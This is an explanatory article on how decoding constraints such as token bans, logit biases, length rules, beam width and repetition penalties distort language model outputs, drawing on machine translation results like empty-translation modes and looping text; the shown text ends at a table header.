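# Unintended side effects of constraining language model outputs during decoding

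## How a decoding constraint changes what a language model writes

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (usually a word or part of a word). A separate procedure, the decoder, turns these probabilities into text. A decoding constraint is a rule that the decoder applies while producing text, such as never using a certain word, limiting how often it repeats another, stopping after 500 tokens, or writing only valid JSON (a standard format for structured data). Programmers like such rules because they need no retraining and because some of them guarantee that the output will comply.

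The side effects arise because probabilities must sum to one. When a decoder forbids some outputs, others become more likely, and nothing ensures that those are good. Since about 2016, researchers and users have seen constrained decoders return unfinished sentences, whitespace that runs to the length limit, misspelled words, and wrong answers in the correct format. A constraint only prevents certain outputs, so checking that the forbidden item is absent does not detect a blank page or a wrong answer. This matters to anyone who bans a word to keep a model's output safe or enforces a format so that another program can read it.

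### From logits to a finished text

Models read and write text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives an average of about four characters per token and splits "ChatGPT is great!" into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". A leading space is part of the token, so "Paris" and " Paris" can be separate entries in the model's vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more.

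At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here v is one token and the sum runs over all tokens. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so every token, however absurd in context, stays possible until the decoder removes it.

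The probability of a whole text y, given a prompt x, follows from the chain rule. It is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The last factor is the probability of the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the text as finished. At every step, the end token and the ordinary words share a total probability of one, so a rule that raises or lowers the probability of some words also changes the chance that the text ends there. The empty text is also a valid output. It consists only of the end token, so its probability is a single factor, while the probability of a long text is the product of hundreds of factors below one.

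### How decoders choose

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences at inference time. Most of these procedures build on a few basic methods.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is fast and deterministic, but it cannot revise earlier choices. A probable first token may therefore leave only improbable continuations. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes this as the garden-path problem.

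Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Without adjustment, it reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, so an output with probability 0.01 turns up in about one run in a hundred. In practice, people usually adjust it. Temperature divides all logits by a constant, and a constant below one sharpens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. These adjustments are meant to avoid the long tail of bad tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. Top-k and top-p are already constraints, since they delete tokens and rescale the rest, but unlike a ban, they select tokens by probability, regardless of content.

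Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the best. It approximates a search for the mode, the complete output with the highest probability under the model. A wider beam usually finds a more probable output than greedy decoding, though Stahlberg notes that this is not certain.

Exact search is guaranteed to find the mode, the most probable text. It can't list every candidate, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) instead drop any partial text as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete text found so far. This is safe because adding a token can't raise a text's probability. The method is too slow for everyday translation, but it can identify search errors, the cases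 in which another decoder has missed the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne also used it to show that the mode of a translation model is often the empty translation.

The mode, a model's single most probable output, can be one that the model almost never writes. Suppose, as Aboulalaâ does, that the leading token has probability 0.45 at every step. Over ten steps, a sampler picks the leading token every time with probability 0.45¹⁰, about one in 2,900, yet that sequence can still be the most probable of all.

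### The kinds of constraint

A hard mask is the bluntest way to constrain decoding. Koo, Liu and He (2024) give a general method in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*. At each step, their algorithm works out which tokens the rule allows and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. Softmax then gives the forbidden tokens probability zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed ones. The decoder picks an allowed token and updates its record of where it is in the rule.

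A decoding constraint changes the model's distribution more when the feasible mass is small. The feasible mass, α, is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens at that step. The decoder divides each allowed token's probability by α. If α is 0.9, those probabilities rise by only about a ninth. If α is 0.01, they become a hundred times larger, and the decoder is choosing among tokens to which the model had given very little probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) includes a toy example in which the feasible mass is close to zero for the first tokens and stays below 0.53 throughout.

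A logit bias is a softer constraint. The user picks a number b, and the decoder adds it to one token's logit, which multiplies the odds of that token against any other by exp(b). OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100, and −100 effectively bans the token. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, by Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, shows how such a bias can affect an answer. Asked for the capital of France, OpenAI's older model GPT-3 gave " Paris" a probability of 41%. A bias of −1 cut that to 20% and raised the fragment " par" to 18%, so greedy decoding still answered " Paris". A bias of −10 produced " paris", which is correct but in lower case, and which GPT-3 assembles from " par" and "is". When Latitude also put a bias on " par", the output became "France is a country", which doesn't answer the question.

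The example also shows that a token is not a word. AI Dungeon lets players ban words from their stories, and many ban "suddenly", which has three single-token forms that differ in capitalization and spacing. Latitude, the game's developer, bans all three. When a word spans several tokens, Latitude suppresses the first, and it acknowledges that this can block acceptable rare words that start with the same token. OpenAI likewise warns that even with a bias of −100, a word can still appear with different capitalization or split into different tokens. Sometimes the substitute is harmless. If "pot" is banned after "To make soup, you'll need a", the model may write "saucepan" instead.

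Repetition penalties are logit biases that change as the text grows. In OpenAI's version the decoder counts how often each token has already appeared, c, and computes

new logit = old logit − c × (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c > 0)

With the frequency and presence penalties both at 0.5, a token that has appeared four times has its logit reduced by 2.5, which divides its odds by about twelve. OpenAI recommends values from about 0.1 to 1 for mild repetition and warns that going up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text. The formula considers only token counts, so it penalizes a comma as much as an equally frequent token in a phrase the model is stuck repeating.

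A maximum length only cuts the output off. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a GPT-3.5 conversation that has used 4,090 of its 4,097 tokens, where the reply breaks off after six. For newer models, reasoning tokens (the working that a model writes before its answer) count toward the same maximum, according to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, so long reasoning can use up the room for the answer. A minimum length is usually a hard mask on the end token for the first n steps, which changes the probabilities of all other tokens and makes the model keep writing where it might have stopped.

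A grammar constrains the structure of the whole text. It may be a regular expression (a pattern for strings, such as "three digits, then a dash"), a JSON schema that lists the required fields, or the syntax of a programming language. The decoder tracks the grammar with an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and masks every token that has no permitted move from the current state. Most of the engineering difficulty comes from tokens that span more than one unit of the grammar. In a function call such as foo(x="bar"), a single token might hold a variable name, the equals sign and the opening quotation mark. Koo and colleagues handle such tokens by combining the grammar's automaton with a second one that converts tokens into characters.

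### Instructions and training

An instruction in the prompt changes the logits by changing the text from which the model computes them, and training changes them by changing the model's parameters. Both can make the model very unlikely to break a rule, but neither guarantees that it won't. A decoding constraint changes the logits after the model has computed them, without changing the model or its prompt.

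The main appeal of constrained decoding is that it guarantees the output's format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Claude models, says that careful prompting can still leave errors such as broken syntax and missing fields, and that constrained decoding removes them. Koo and colleagues likewise note that tuning a model on a format improves compliance without ensuring it, especially in small models. Prompting, however, can be used for a wider range of requirements. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) recommends it for requirements that are hard to satisfy, such as producing a valid proof in a formal language.

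Training and prompting combine well with constrained decoding. If they have already moved nearly all the probability onto valid outputs, the mask has little left to distort. In 2024, OpenAI both trained a model on complicated schemas and constrained its output. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the result matched the schema in 100% of its tests, against under 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Because the comparison changes both the model and the decoder, it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed. It also measures only format, and output can match a schema and still contain false values.

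The controls available to users have changed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI fixes the presence penalty of its Kimi K2.6 at zero. OpenAI still documents logit biases and penalties, though support varies by model. Schema constraints are better supported, and Anthropic offers them on more than a dozen models, including several from 2026. Grammar constraints therefore probably matter most now for users of hosted models, while people who run a model on their own hardware can still apply any of these constraints.

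### An invented example with 95 outputs

Suppose a model can produce exactly 95 different texts in response to a request. In this invented example, the empty output has probability 0.04, a word-for-word copy of the input has 0.03, and each of 93 good answers has 0.01.

This model is decent by one standard, since sampling from it gives a good answer 93% of the time. But exact search returns the empty output, because its probability of 0.04 is the highest on the list. Banning the empty output makes search return the copy, and search returns a good answer only when both are banned.

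| Banned | Exact search returns | Chance that a sample is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The empty output | 93% |
| The empty output | The copy of the input | 96.9% |
| The empty output and the copy | One of the good answers | 100% |

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model would behave as in the example if its training data contained a little noise of the right kind. Probability is split among many good answers, whereas a blank or a copy is always the same text, so its probability isn't divided. If a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction of the training examples are replaced at random by one of 10 bad outputs, a bad output becomes the mode once that fraction exceeds one third. The threshold falls as the number of good answers grows, and in the 95-output example a total probability of 7% for bad outputs is more than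 enough.

Noise in the training data can also degrade sampled text without harming the result of a search for the most probable text. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model of those stories contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none, but the most probable story (the mode) has no errors.

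A ban raises two separate questions. The first is which output becomes the new mode, because exact search will return that output and greedy decoding and beam search are likely to move toward it. In the example, the new mode after the first ban is another bad output, so the user has gained nothing.

For sampling, it also matters how the removed probability is divided among the remaining outputs. The table assumes that it is divided in proportion to their original probabilities. Removing the empty output means dividing every remaining probability by 0.96, so the copy rises to 3.1% and each good answer to 1.04%. The result is the conditional distribution, which is the model's distribution over complete texts, restricted to the permitted ones and rescaled. Rejection sampling produces it by drawing complete texts until one satisfies the constraint, which can take very many draws when such texts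 are rare. Masking one token at a time takes far less computation but may not give the same probabilities. In a small example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), three valid strings that are equally likely under the model come out with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

Moving probability around can also be beneficial. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that a constraint on the final answer generally improves it because the constraint moves probability from invalid answers to valid ones. The right-hand column of the table is consistent with this, since each ban raises the share of good samples. In the middle column, however, the first ban replaces one useless output with another, so whether that ban helps depends on the decoder.

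## Beam search, length rules and the empty translation, 2016–2019

Some machine translation systems of the mid-2010s behaved like the invented model with 95 outputs. Past a certain point, the more thoroughly their decoders searched for the most probable translation, the worse the result became. Researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because older statistical systems often kept 100 to 500 partial translations at each step, and a wider beam usually found a translation that was both more probable and better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width of neural systems for eight language pairs and found that quality peaked and then declined in almost every case. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality declined mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

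Most of the evidence comes as BLEU scores. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a machine translation matches one or more human translations, called references. For n from one to four, let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, give a formula equivalent to

BLEU = bp × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where bp = min(1, e^(1 − 1/r))

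Here r is the output length divided by the reference length. The brevity penalty, bp, prevents a system from scoring well by outputting only a few safe words. An output at 90% of the reference length keeps 89% of its score, and one at 50% keeps 37%.

In *Neural Machine Translation with Reconstruction*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2016) translated Chinese into English with beams of 10, 100 and 1,000. As the beam widened, the average output shrank from 29.9 words to 17.9 and then to 4.6, compared with 27.0 in the references, and BLEU fell from 35.5 to 25.8 and then to 1.4.

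*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) reports that a Russian–English system's BLEU score fell from 24.9 with a beam of 10 to 3.7 with a beam of 1,000, where 37.3% of its outputs were empty. The ratio of output length to reference length fell from 0.90 to 0.31. Without BLEU's heavy penalty for short output, the scores would be about 28 and 34, so the remaining words matched the references at least as well as before. The translations were worse because content was missing. METEOR, a second automatic metric, also fell, from 30.9 to 12.8, so the damage was not just an effect of BLEU's penalty. On sentences of ten words or fewer, the wider beam lowered BLEU by less than 2 points.

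Developers kept the beam narrow. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a decoder that typically kept 8 to 12 partial translations and translated almost as well with 4 or 2. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports a "sweet spot" in beam width where beam search beat greedy decoding by more than one BLEU point. The narrow beam therefore acted as an undeclared constraint, because it kept the decoder from finding probable but bad outputs that a wider beam could reach.

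### Why a wider beam finds shorter texts

Decoders usually work with the logarithm of a text's probability, which turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum:

s(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(y_m)

Each probability is below one, so each logarithm is negative and every added token lowers the score. Suppose a correct translation has 20 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6 and then ends the text with near certainty. The translation's probability is 0.6²⁰, about one in 27,000, which is a score of −10.2. If the model gives the end token a probability of one in 20,000 at the first step, the empty translation scores higher, at −9.9. A 40-token translation with the same probability per token would outscore the empty one only if the end token's probability at the first step were below about one in 750 million.

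Murray and Chiang describe this as a budgeting problem. The probability of the end token at each step sets the score that any longer translation has to beat, so the model has to estimate the score of the whole sentence before the decoder has written it. Their example is the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation scores −10.1, and the correct translation is already below that by the third step. But the empty translation ranks only 622nd among the candidates at the first step, so a beam of 10 or 100 discards it immediately. A beam of 1,000 keeps it, and the correct translation can then no longer win.

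Wider beams also favor truncated translations. Yang and colleagues found that wider beams reach the end token earlier because they explore more candidates, and that shorter finished candidates then tend to have better scores. They also point out that older statistical systems avoided this problem, even with huge beams, because they stopped when they had translated every part of the input. A neural system stops when it produces the end token, even if it hasn't covered the input.

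Murray and Chiang attribute the model's overrating of early endings to label bias, a weakness of models that build a text one step at a time and make the probabilities at each step sum to one. They illustrate it with a toy system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" word by word. The system first gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. The 0.6 then splits evenly among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", so each of those translations gets 0.2. All of the 0.4 goes to "autogyro", which makes "an autogyro" the most probable translation. Greedy decoding avoids it by committing to "a". The end token is an extreme case of label bias because nothing can follow it, so a finished text never has to split its probability among continuations.

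Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, trace the bias toward short outputs to training. Their chat-suggestion model favored short replies even after training on billions of examples. When a correct reply has many tokens and a wrong reply has one, the gap between their scores is the difference at the first token plus the log-probabilities of the correct reply's later tokens, which are never positive. Training separates the two replies only at the first token, and there is little more to gain there once the correct first token is comfortably ahead, but the later tokens still lower the long reply's score.

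In an artificial test, Sountsov and Sarawagi generated data in which the best long sequence had probability 0.54 at any length and a one-token sequence had 0.40. They trained a step-by-step model with a penalty on large parameter values, a common way to prevent overfitting. The model failed to rank the long sequence first once that sequence exceeded two tokens. With two-token sequences and no penalty, the same kind of model learned as large a gap as one trained on whole sequences. This suggests that generating text step by step causes the bias only when training is also imperfect. Sountsov and Sarawagi likewise say that with unlimited data and capacity, the model would represent all lengths correctly.

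### Length normalization and word rewards

Developers responded by changing the score that beam search maximizes. With m as the number of tokens in the text, the usual corrections were:

- Length normalization: s(y) / m
- Google's version: s(y) × 6^α / (5 + m)^α
- Word reward: s(y) + γ × m

Length normalization ranks texts by their average log-probability per token. In the 20-token example, counting the end token, the correct translation averages about −0.5 and the empty one −9.9, so the correct one ranks higher. Google's version softens this correction with a parameter α. Setting α to zero gives the raw score, and larger values favor longer texts more strongly.

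A word reward multiplies the probability of each token by exp(γ). With γ at 0.6, the score of the correct translation rises from −10.2 to +1.8, while the empty one stays at −9.9. This resembles a logit bias on every token except the end token, but the results are not rescaled afterward, so they are no longer probabilities. In this example, an average token lowers the score by 0.51 and the reward adds 0.6, so each extra token of average difficulty improves the score. A reward that is slightly too large can therefore make long outputs win because of their length.

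These corrections worked well against the beam problem. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system, a tuned word reward raised BLEU at a beam of 1,000 from 3.7 to 25.7, and length normalization raised it to 25.3. The corrections also helped at the beam widths people used in practice, where outputs had been about 10% too short. At a beam of 10, the word reward raised BLEU from 24.9 to 26.5, and length normalization raised it to 26.2.

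The best size for the reward, γ, depends on the language pair and the beam size, though. Murray and Chiang tuned it on about a thousand sentences, raising γ when outputs were too short and lowering it when they were too long. For Russian–English, the best value fell from 0.72 at a beam of 10 to 0.56 at a beam of 1,000. At a beam of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French, although the two systems shared an architecture and a dataset. Varying γ between 0 and 1.2 changed the German–English score by more than 5 points.

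Length normalization has no parameter to tune, but it can favor padded outputs, because an extra token raises the average score whenever it is more predictable than the average of the tokens before it. With normalization and a beam of 1,000, Tu and colleagues' outputs grew to 33.9 words, about a quarter longer than the references. BLEU was 29.5, far better than the 1.4 without normalization but five points lower than with normalization at a beam of 10.

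Yang and colleagues, also translating Chinese into English, found the opposite error, with normalized outputs only 88% as long as the references. This was partly because their software, by default, stopped as soon as the leading candidate in the beam was complete. That is safe with raw scores, because no later candidate can overtake the leader, but with normalization a longer one still can. Continuing until no candidate could overtake the leader added about 0.9 BLEU points. A bounded word reward, which adds a bonus for each token only up to a predicted length, worked better. On the test set with wide beams, it scored 36.1 BLEU, against 34.3 for plain length normalization, and its outputs were 97% as long as the references.

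Google's tuning results show that too strong a correction can lower translation scores. Its engineers combined α with a second setting, β, which penalizes translations that appear to skip parts of the source. On an English–French development set, translations scored 30.3 BLEU with no correction, 31.4 with the best settings and 27.2 with both settings at 1.0. After further training that rewarded good whole sentences, the best settings added only 0.2 points. This fits Sountsov and Sarawagi's diagnosis, since a model trained on whole sentences benefited less from a correction in the decoder.

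Researchers disagreed about how to regard these length rules. Murray and Chiang considered them a repair to the model, to be trained like any other part of it, although they are usually presented as changes to the search. Stahlberg and Byrne called length normalization and word rewards heuristics that lack a probabilistic justification and often need retuning when the beam width changes. The shifting values of γ support that objection for word rewards, but there is less support for it in the case of length normalization, whose score stayed between 26.2 and 26.3 on Murray and Chiang's Russian–English test as the beam grew from 10 to 150.

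### The exact search of 2019

Beam search leaves a question open, because even a beam of 1,000 may miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne settled it with their exact search, which works depth-first: it follows one partial translation as far as it is worth following before trying the next. Since scores only fall as a text grows, it can cut branches safely:

1. Run ordinary beam search and take the score of its output as the bound. The mode can't score lower than this.
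2. Starting from a blank page, try the end token first. If the resulting complete text beats the bound, store it and make its score the new bound.
3. Try every other token in turn. If the partial text now scores below the bound, abandon it, along with every text that begins with it. Otherwise repeat steps 2 and 3 from the longer partial text.
4. When a partial text has no continuations left to try, go back one token. When nothing is left anywhere, the stored text is the mode.

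Suppose beam search returns a translation that scores −8 and the empty text scores −7. An exact search that starts with −8 as its lower bound raises the bound to −7 at the first step. It can then drop a partial text once its score falls to −7.1, instead of extending it until it falls below −8, so a probable empty translation makes the search faster.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this on all 2,169 sentences of a 2015 English–German news test set, using a Transformer, which had by then become the standard neural architecture for translation.

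| Decoder | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Exact search, which makes no search errors, was useless as a decoder, and the best decoder, beam search with a beam of 10, missed the model's most probable translation (the mode) in 57.7% of sentences. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so every sentence whose mode was empty counts as a search error. Those sentences account for 51.8 of the 57.7 percentage points. Among the remaining sentences, beam search missed the mode only about one time in eight. Most of its search errors were therefore failures to return an empty translation, and these errors made the system usable. Widening the beam to 100 took ten times as long and still left search errors in 53.6% of sentences.

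Other models also had empty modes. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with an older recurrent network and 41.2% with a convolutional network. The share fell to 25.8% with a larger Transformer, which also translated better. Empty modes were most common for long sentences, and with the standard Transformer they occurred for almost every source sentence above 40 tokens. The budgeting problem predicts this, because the more tokens a translation needs, the lower the probability of an immediate end token must be to keep the empty translation from becoming the mode.

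### Length constraints on exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne then excluded short outputs from the search, first by requiring the translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence. This ruled out the empty output, but a cluster of translations appeared at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. They concluded that the model has an inherent bias toward short outputs, which a length constraint can't fix.

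They also ran exact search at fixed lengths, once at the length of the beam-10 output and once at the length of the reference, and compared it with length normalization. The pruning rule does not work with normalization, because lengthening a text can raise its average score. The modified search therefore keeps a separate bound for each length and drops a partial text only when that text can no longer match the beam-10 output's average score at any allowed length.

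| Search | Length rule | BLEU | Output length / reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | None | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | None | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact | Same length as beam-10 output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | Same length as reference | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam of 10 | Length normalization | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact | Length normalization | 36.4 | 1.03 |

None of these runs covered the whole test set. Ruling out short texts lowers the bound and slows the search, and Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. The minimum-length run covered 73.0% of the sentences, and the runs in the table covered 48.3%. The covered sentences were easier. Beam search scored 37.0 on them, against 30.3 on the full set, and unconstrained exact search scored 27.2, against 2.1. The table probably leaves out most of the sentences with an empty mode, so it is weak evidence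 of how the length rules would do on the long sentences that needed them most.

### Whether a length constraint can cure the bias

Stahlberg and Byrne's conclusion holds for a minimum length because banning some texts doesn't change the order of the rest, as in the 95-output example. Exact search therefore returns the highest-ranked text that the rule allows. If most of the texts near the top of the original ranking are short, that text is likely to be one of the shortest allowed.

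The bias toward short translations remains strong in the 20-token example. Truncation raises a translation's probability by leaving out tokens, but lowers it by adding an improbable end token. The truncated translation is more probable than the full one if the end token's probability at that point exceeds 0.6 to the power of the number of tokens left out.

| Tokens left out | Truncated text wins if the end token's probability exceeds |
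|---|---|
| 20 (the empty text) | 1 in 27,000 |
| 15 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 165 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 |

With a minimum of five tokens, a quarter of the full length, a truncated text still wins whenever the model gives the end token a probability above 1 in 2,100. The end token can easily exceed that, especially at the end of a clause, where a sentence could plausibly stop. This may be why the outputs in Stahlberg and Byrne's cluster were somewhat longer than the minimum instead of exactly at it. Raising the minimum helps because the threshold rises quickly, but setting the minimum close to the right length requires knowing that length.

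If the empty text has a probability of 1 in 20,000, banning it leaves the other outputs with 0.99995 of the probability mass, so the rule would barely affect sampling.

The conclusion is too broad for length constraints in general. When every candidate has the same length, none can score better by being shorter, and Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length runs support this. Exact search matched the beam at 37.0 when restricted to the beam-10 length, and did better than the beam when given the reference length. However, a translation system in use has no reference translation to take a length from, and the beam-10 length comes from the decoder that exact search was supposed to improve on. These runs show that constraining the length can repair the output on the easier half of the test set. The constraint doesn't change the model's probabilities, which are what Stahlberg and Byrne meant by an unsolved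 modeling problem. Experiments from 2020 onward took fixed-length search further.

Their case against length normalization is weaker than it looks. They stress that exact search with normalization scored 36.4, below the plain beam's 37.0. But normalized beams of 10 and 30 both scored 36.3, so the shortfall comes from normalization itself, which produced slightly long outputs, and more thorough search did no further harm. On these sentences, at least, normalization did fix the beam problem, though it lowered scores by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

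No length rule can tell a correct translation from an incorrect one of the same length. Tu and colleagues had shown in 2016 that wide beams contain better candidates than the decoder selects. On their test sets, using the references to choose the best candidate from each list would have scored 34.3 at a beam of 10 and 40.2 at a beam of 100. The score for the decoder's actual choices fell from 30.7 to 28.0, even though the decoder normalized for length at the wider beam.

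They therefore added a score for content. A second network reconstructed the source sentence from the translation model's internal state, and candidates ranked higher when it could recover more of the source. With this score, a wider beam helped again. BLEU on the validation set rose from 36.3 at a beam of 10 to 37.8 at a beam of 1,000, and the average length settled at 26.6 words, close to the references' 27.0, without any length rule. The gain isn't due to the decoder alone, because they also trained the translation model with the reconstruction objective. Changes to training can also directly reduce how often the empty translation is the most probable one. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) cut this from 64.7% of sentences to 0.93% by adding machine-made translations to the training data.

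## Penalties against repetition, from 2017

In open-ended text, such as a story or a news article, a search for the most probable continuation often ends in a loop. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns. With a beam width of 32, the continuation credited a study to the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México and then repeated the university's name over and over. With a beam width of 64 or more, the output was empty, as often happened in translation with the widest beams.

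Holtzman and colleagues also had GPT-2 continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column of the table, calculated from their perplexity scores, is the geometric mean of the probabilities GPT-2 gave the tokens.

| Text | Ends in a loop | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|
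| Human | 0.28% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 67% |
| Beam of 16 | 28.94% | 68% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 29% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.36% | 8% |
| Unadjusted sampling | 0.22% | 4% |

Language models assign high probability to loops because repeated text is easy to predict. Adding a new 20-token sentence multiplies a text's probability by about 10⁻²² if each token has a probability of 8%, the average for human text. Repeating a 20-token sentence multiplies it by 0.67 if the model gives each repeated token a probability of 98%.

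### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how a model's token probabilities change as a sentence is repeated. They trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. More than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off.

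Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even with random tokens, but it was stronger for sentences with a high initial probability. Greedy decoding and beam search produce such sentences, so they are especially likely to start a loop and then get stuck in it.

The effect also appears when a model writes freely. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) looked for four-token sequences in GPT2-XL's output that recurred with a higher average probability than they had the previous time. These made up 38% of the sequences under greedy decoding and 1.7% under top-p sampling.

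It is less clear why models learn to repeat themselves. Xu and colleagues suggest that copying from the context is an easy shortcut for the model. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text is never the most probable text. They also conjecture that larger models would still have this problem if they were trained only to predict the next word. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, report that recent chat models largely no longer need a penalty, even with greedy decoding, and credit advances in training. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because chat models are trained on more than next-word prediction.

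### Blocking repeated sequences

The simplest remedy is a hard mask against repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, noticed that human summaries of news articles almost never repeat a trigram, or three-token sequence, so they prevented their model from doing so. At each step, if the last two tokens have already occurred together in the summary, the decoder sets the probability of any token that followed them to zero.

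Trigram blocking spread quickly. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that the best summarizers of the time combined it with a length penalty. The paper also reports that reference summaries in the standard CNN/Daily Mail news dataset average 61 tokens. Trigram blocking excludes little that a person would write in a text that short.

A ban on repeated trigrams excludes more in longer texts, because every new token adds another trigram to the banned list. Suppose that "European", "Central" and "Bank" are single tokens and that an article has already mentioned the European Central Bank. When the decoder next writes "European Central", it can't write "Bank". If the model gave "Bank" a probability of 0.98, the other tokens share the remaining 0.02, and rescaling makes each of them 50 times more likely. The result may be the name of an institution that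 doesn't exist. Beam search can sometimes avoid this by switching to a partial text that uses "the ECB" instead, but greedy decoding can't go back and replace "European Central".

*Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (2021) describes a rule against repetition for systems that build summaries from whole sentences of the source. The system skips any sentence that shares a trigram with one it has already chosen. This helps on CNN/Daily Mail but can lower scores on scientific papers from PubMed and arXiv, perhaps because technical terms of three or more words recur in them.

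In *Context Tokens Are Anchors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how n-gram penalties affect the accuracy of answers from LLaDA-V. This model answers questions about images and fills in many tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. A caching method that speeds it up also makes it repeat itself. The repetition rate below is the share of tokens identical to the previous token, and the accuracy is on math questions about images.

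| Setup | Repetition rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 0% | 59.7% |
| Cache | 6.9% | 54.9% |
| Cache, two-token penalty | 2.4% | 54.0% |
| Cache, three-token penalty | 3.2% | 54.3% |
| Cache, repair to the model's attention | 1.3% | 59.7% |

The penalties removed more than half of the repetition, but accuracy fell slightly further. Zhao and colleagues think forced substitutions probably disrupted the meaning. The further drop was less than one point, so it could be chance, and the model is unusual. The more informative result is that the penalties recovered none of the accuracy lost to caching, while a repair aimed at the cause recovered all of it. According to the machine learning author Sebastian Raschka, the decoder is probably part of the problem if greedy decoding loops but moderate sampling usually doesn't. If every method loops on many prompts, he recommends checking the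 model, its data or its prompt template.

### The repetition penalty

Sampling avoids most loops without any rule about repetition, but it can spoil factual answers. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Australia. Canberra is the most probable answer, but Melbourne and Sydney also have some probability, so a sampler will sometimes pick them. Keskar and colleagues wanted the reliability of greedy decoding without its loops. Their repetition penalty divides the logit of every token that the decoder has already generated by a constant θ:

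new logit = old logit / θ, if the token has already appeared

They found that a θ of about 1.2 worked well with greedy decoding and noted that the method succeeds only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

The formula fails when a logit is negative. Dividing −6 by 1.2 gives −5, a higher logit, so the penalty makes the repeated token more likely. Common implementations, including the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library, avoid this by multiplying negative logits by θ and dividing only positive ones.

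| Old logit | After division by 1.2 | Effect on odds | With the corrected rule | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
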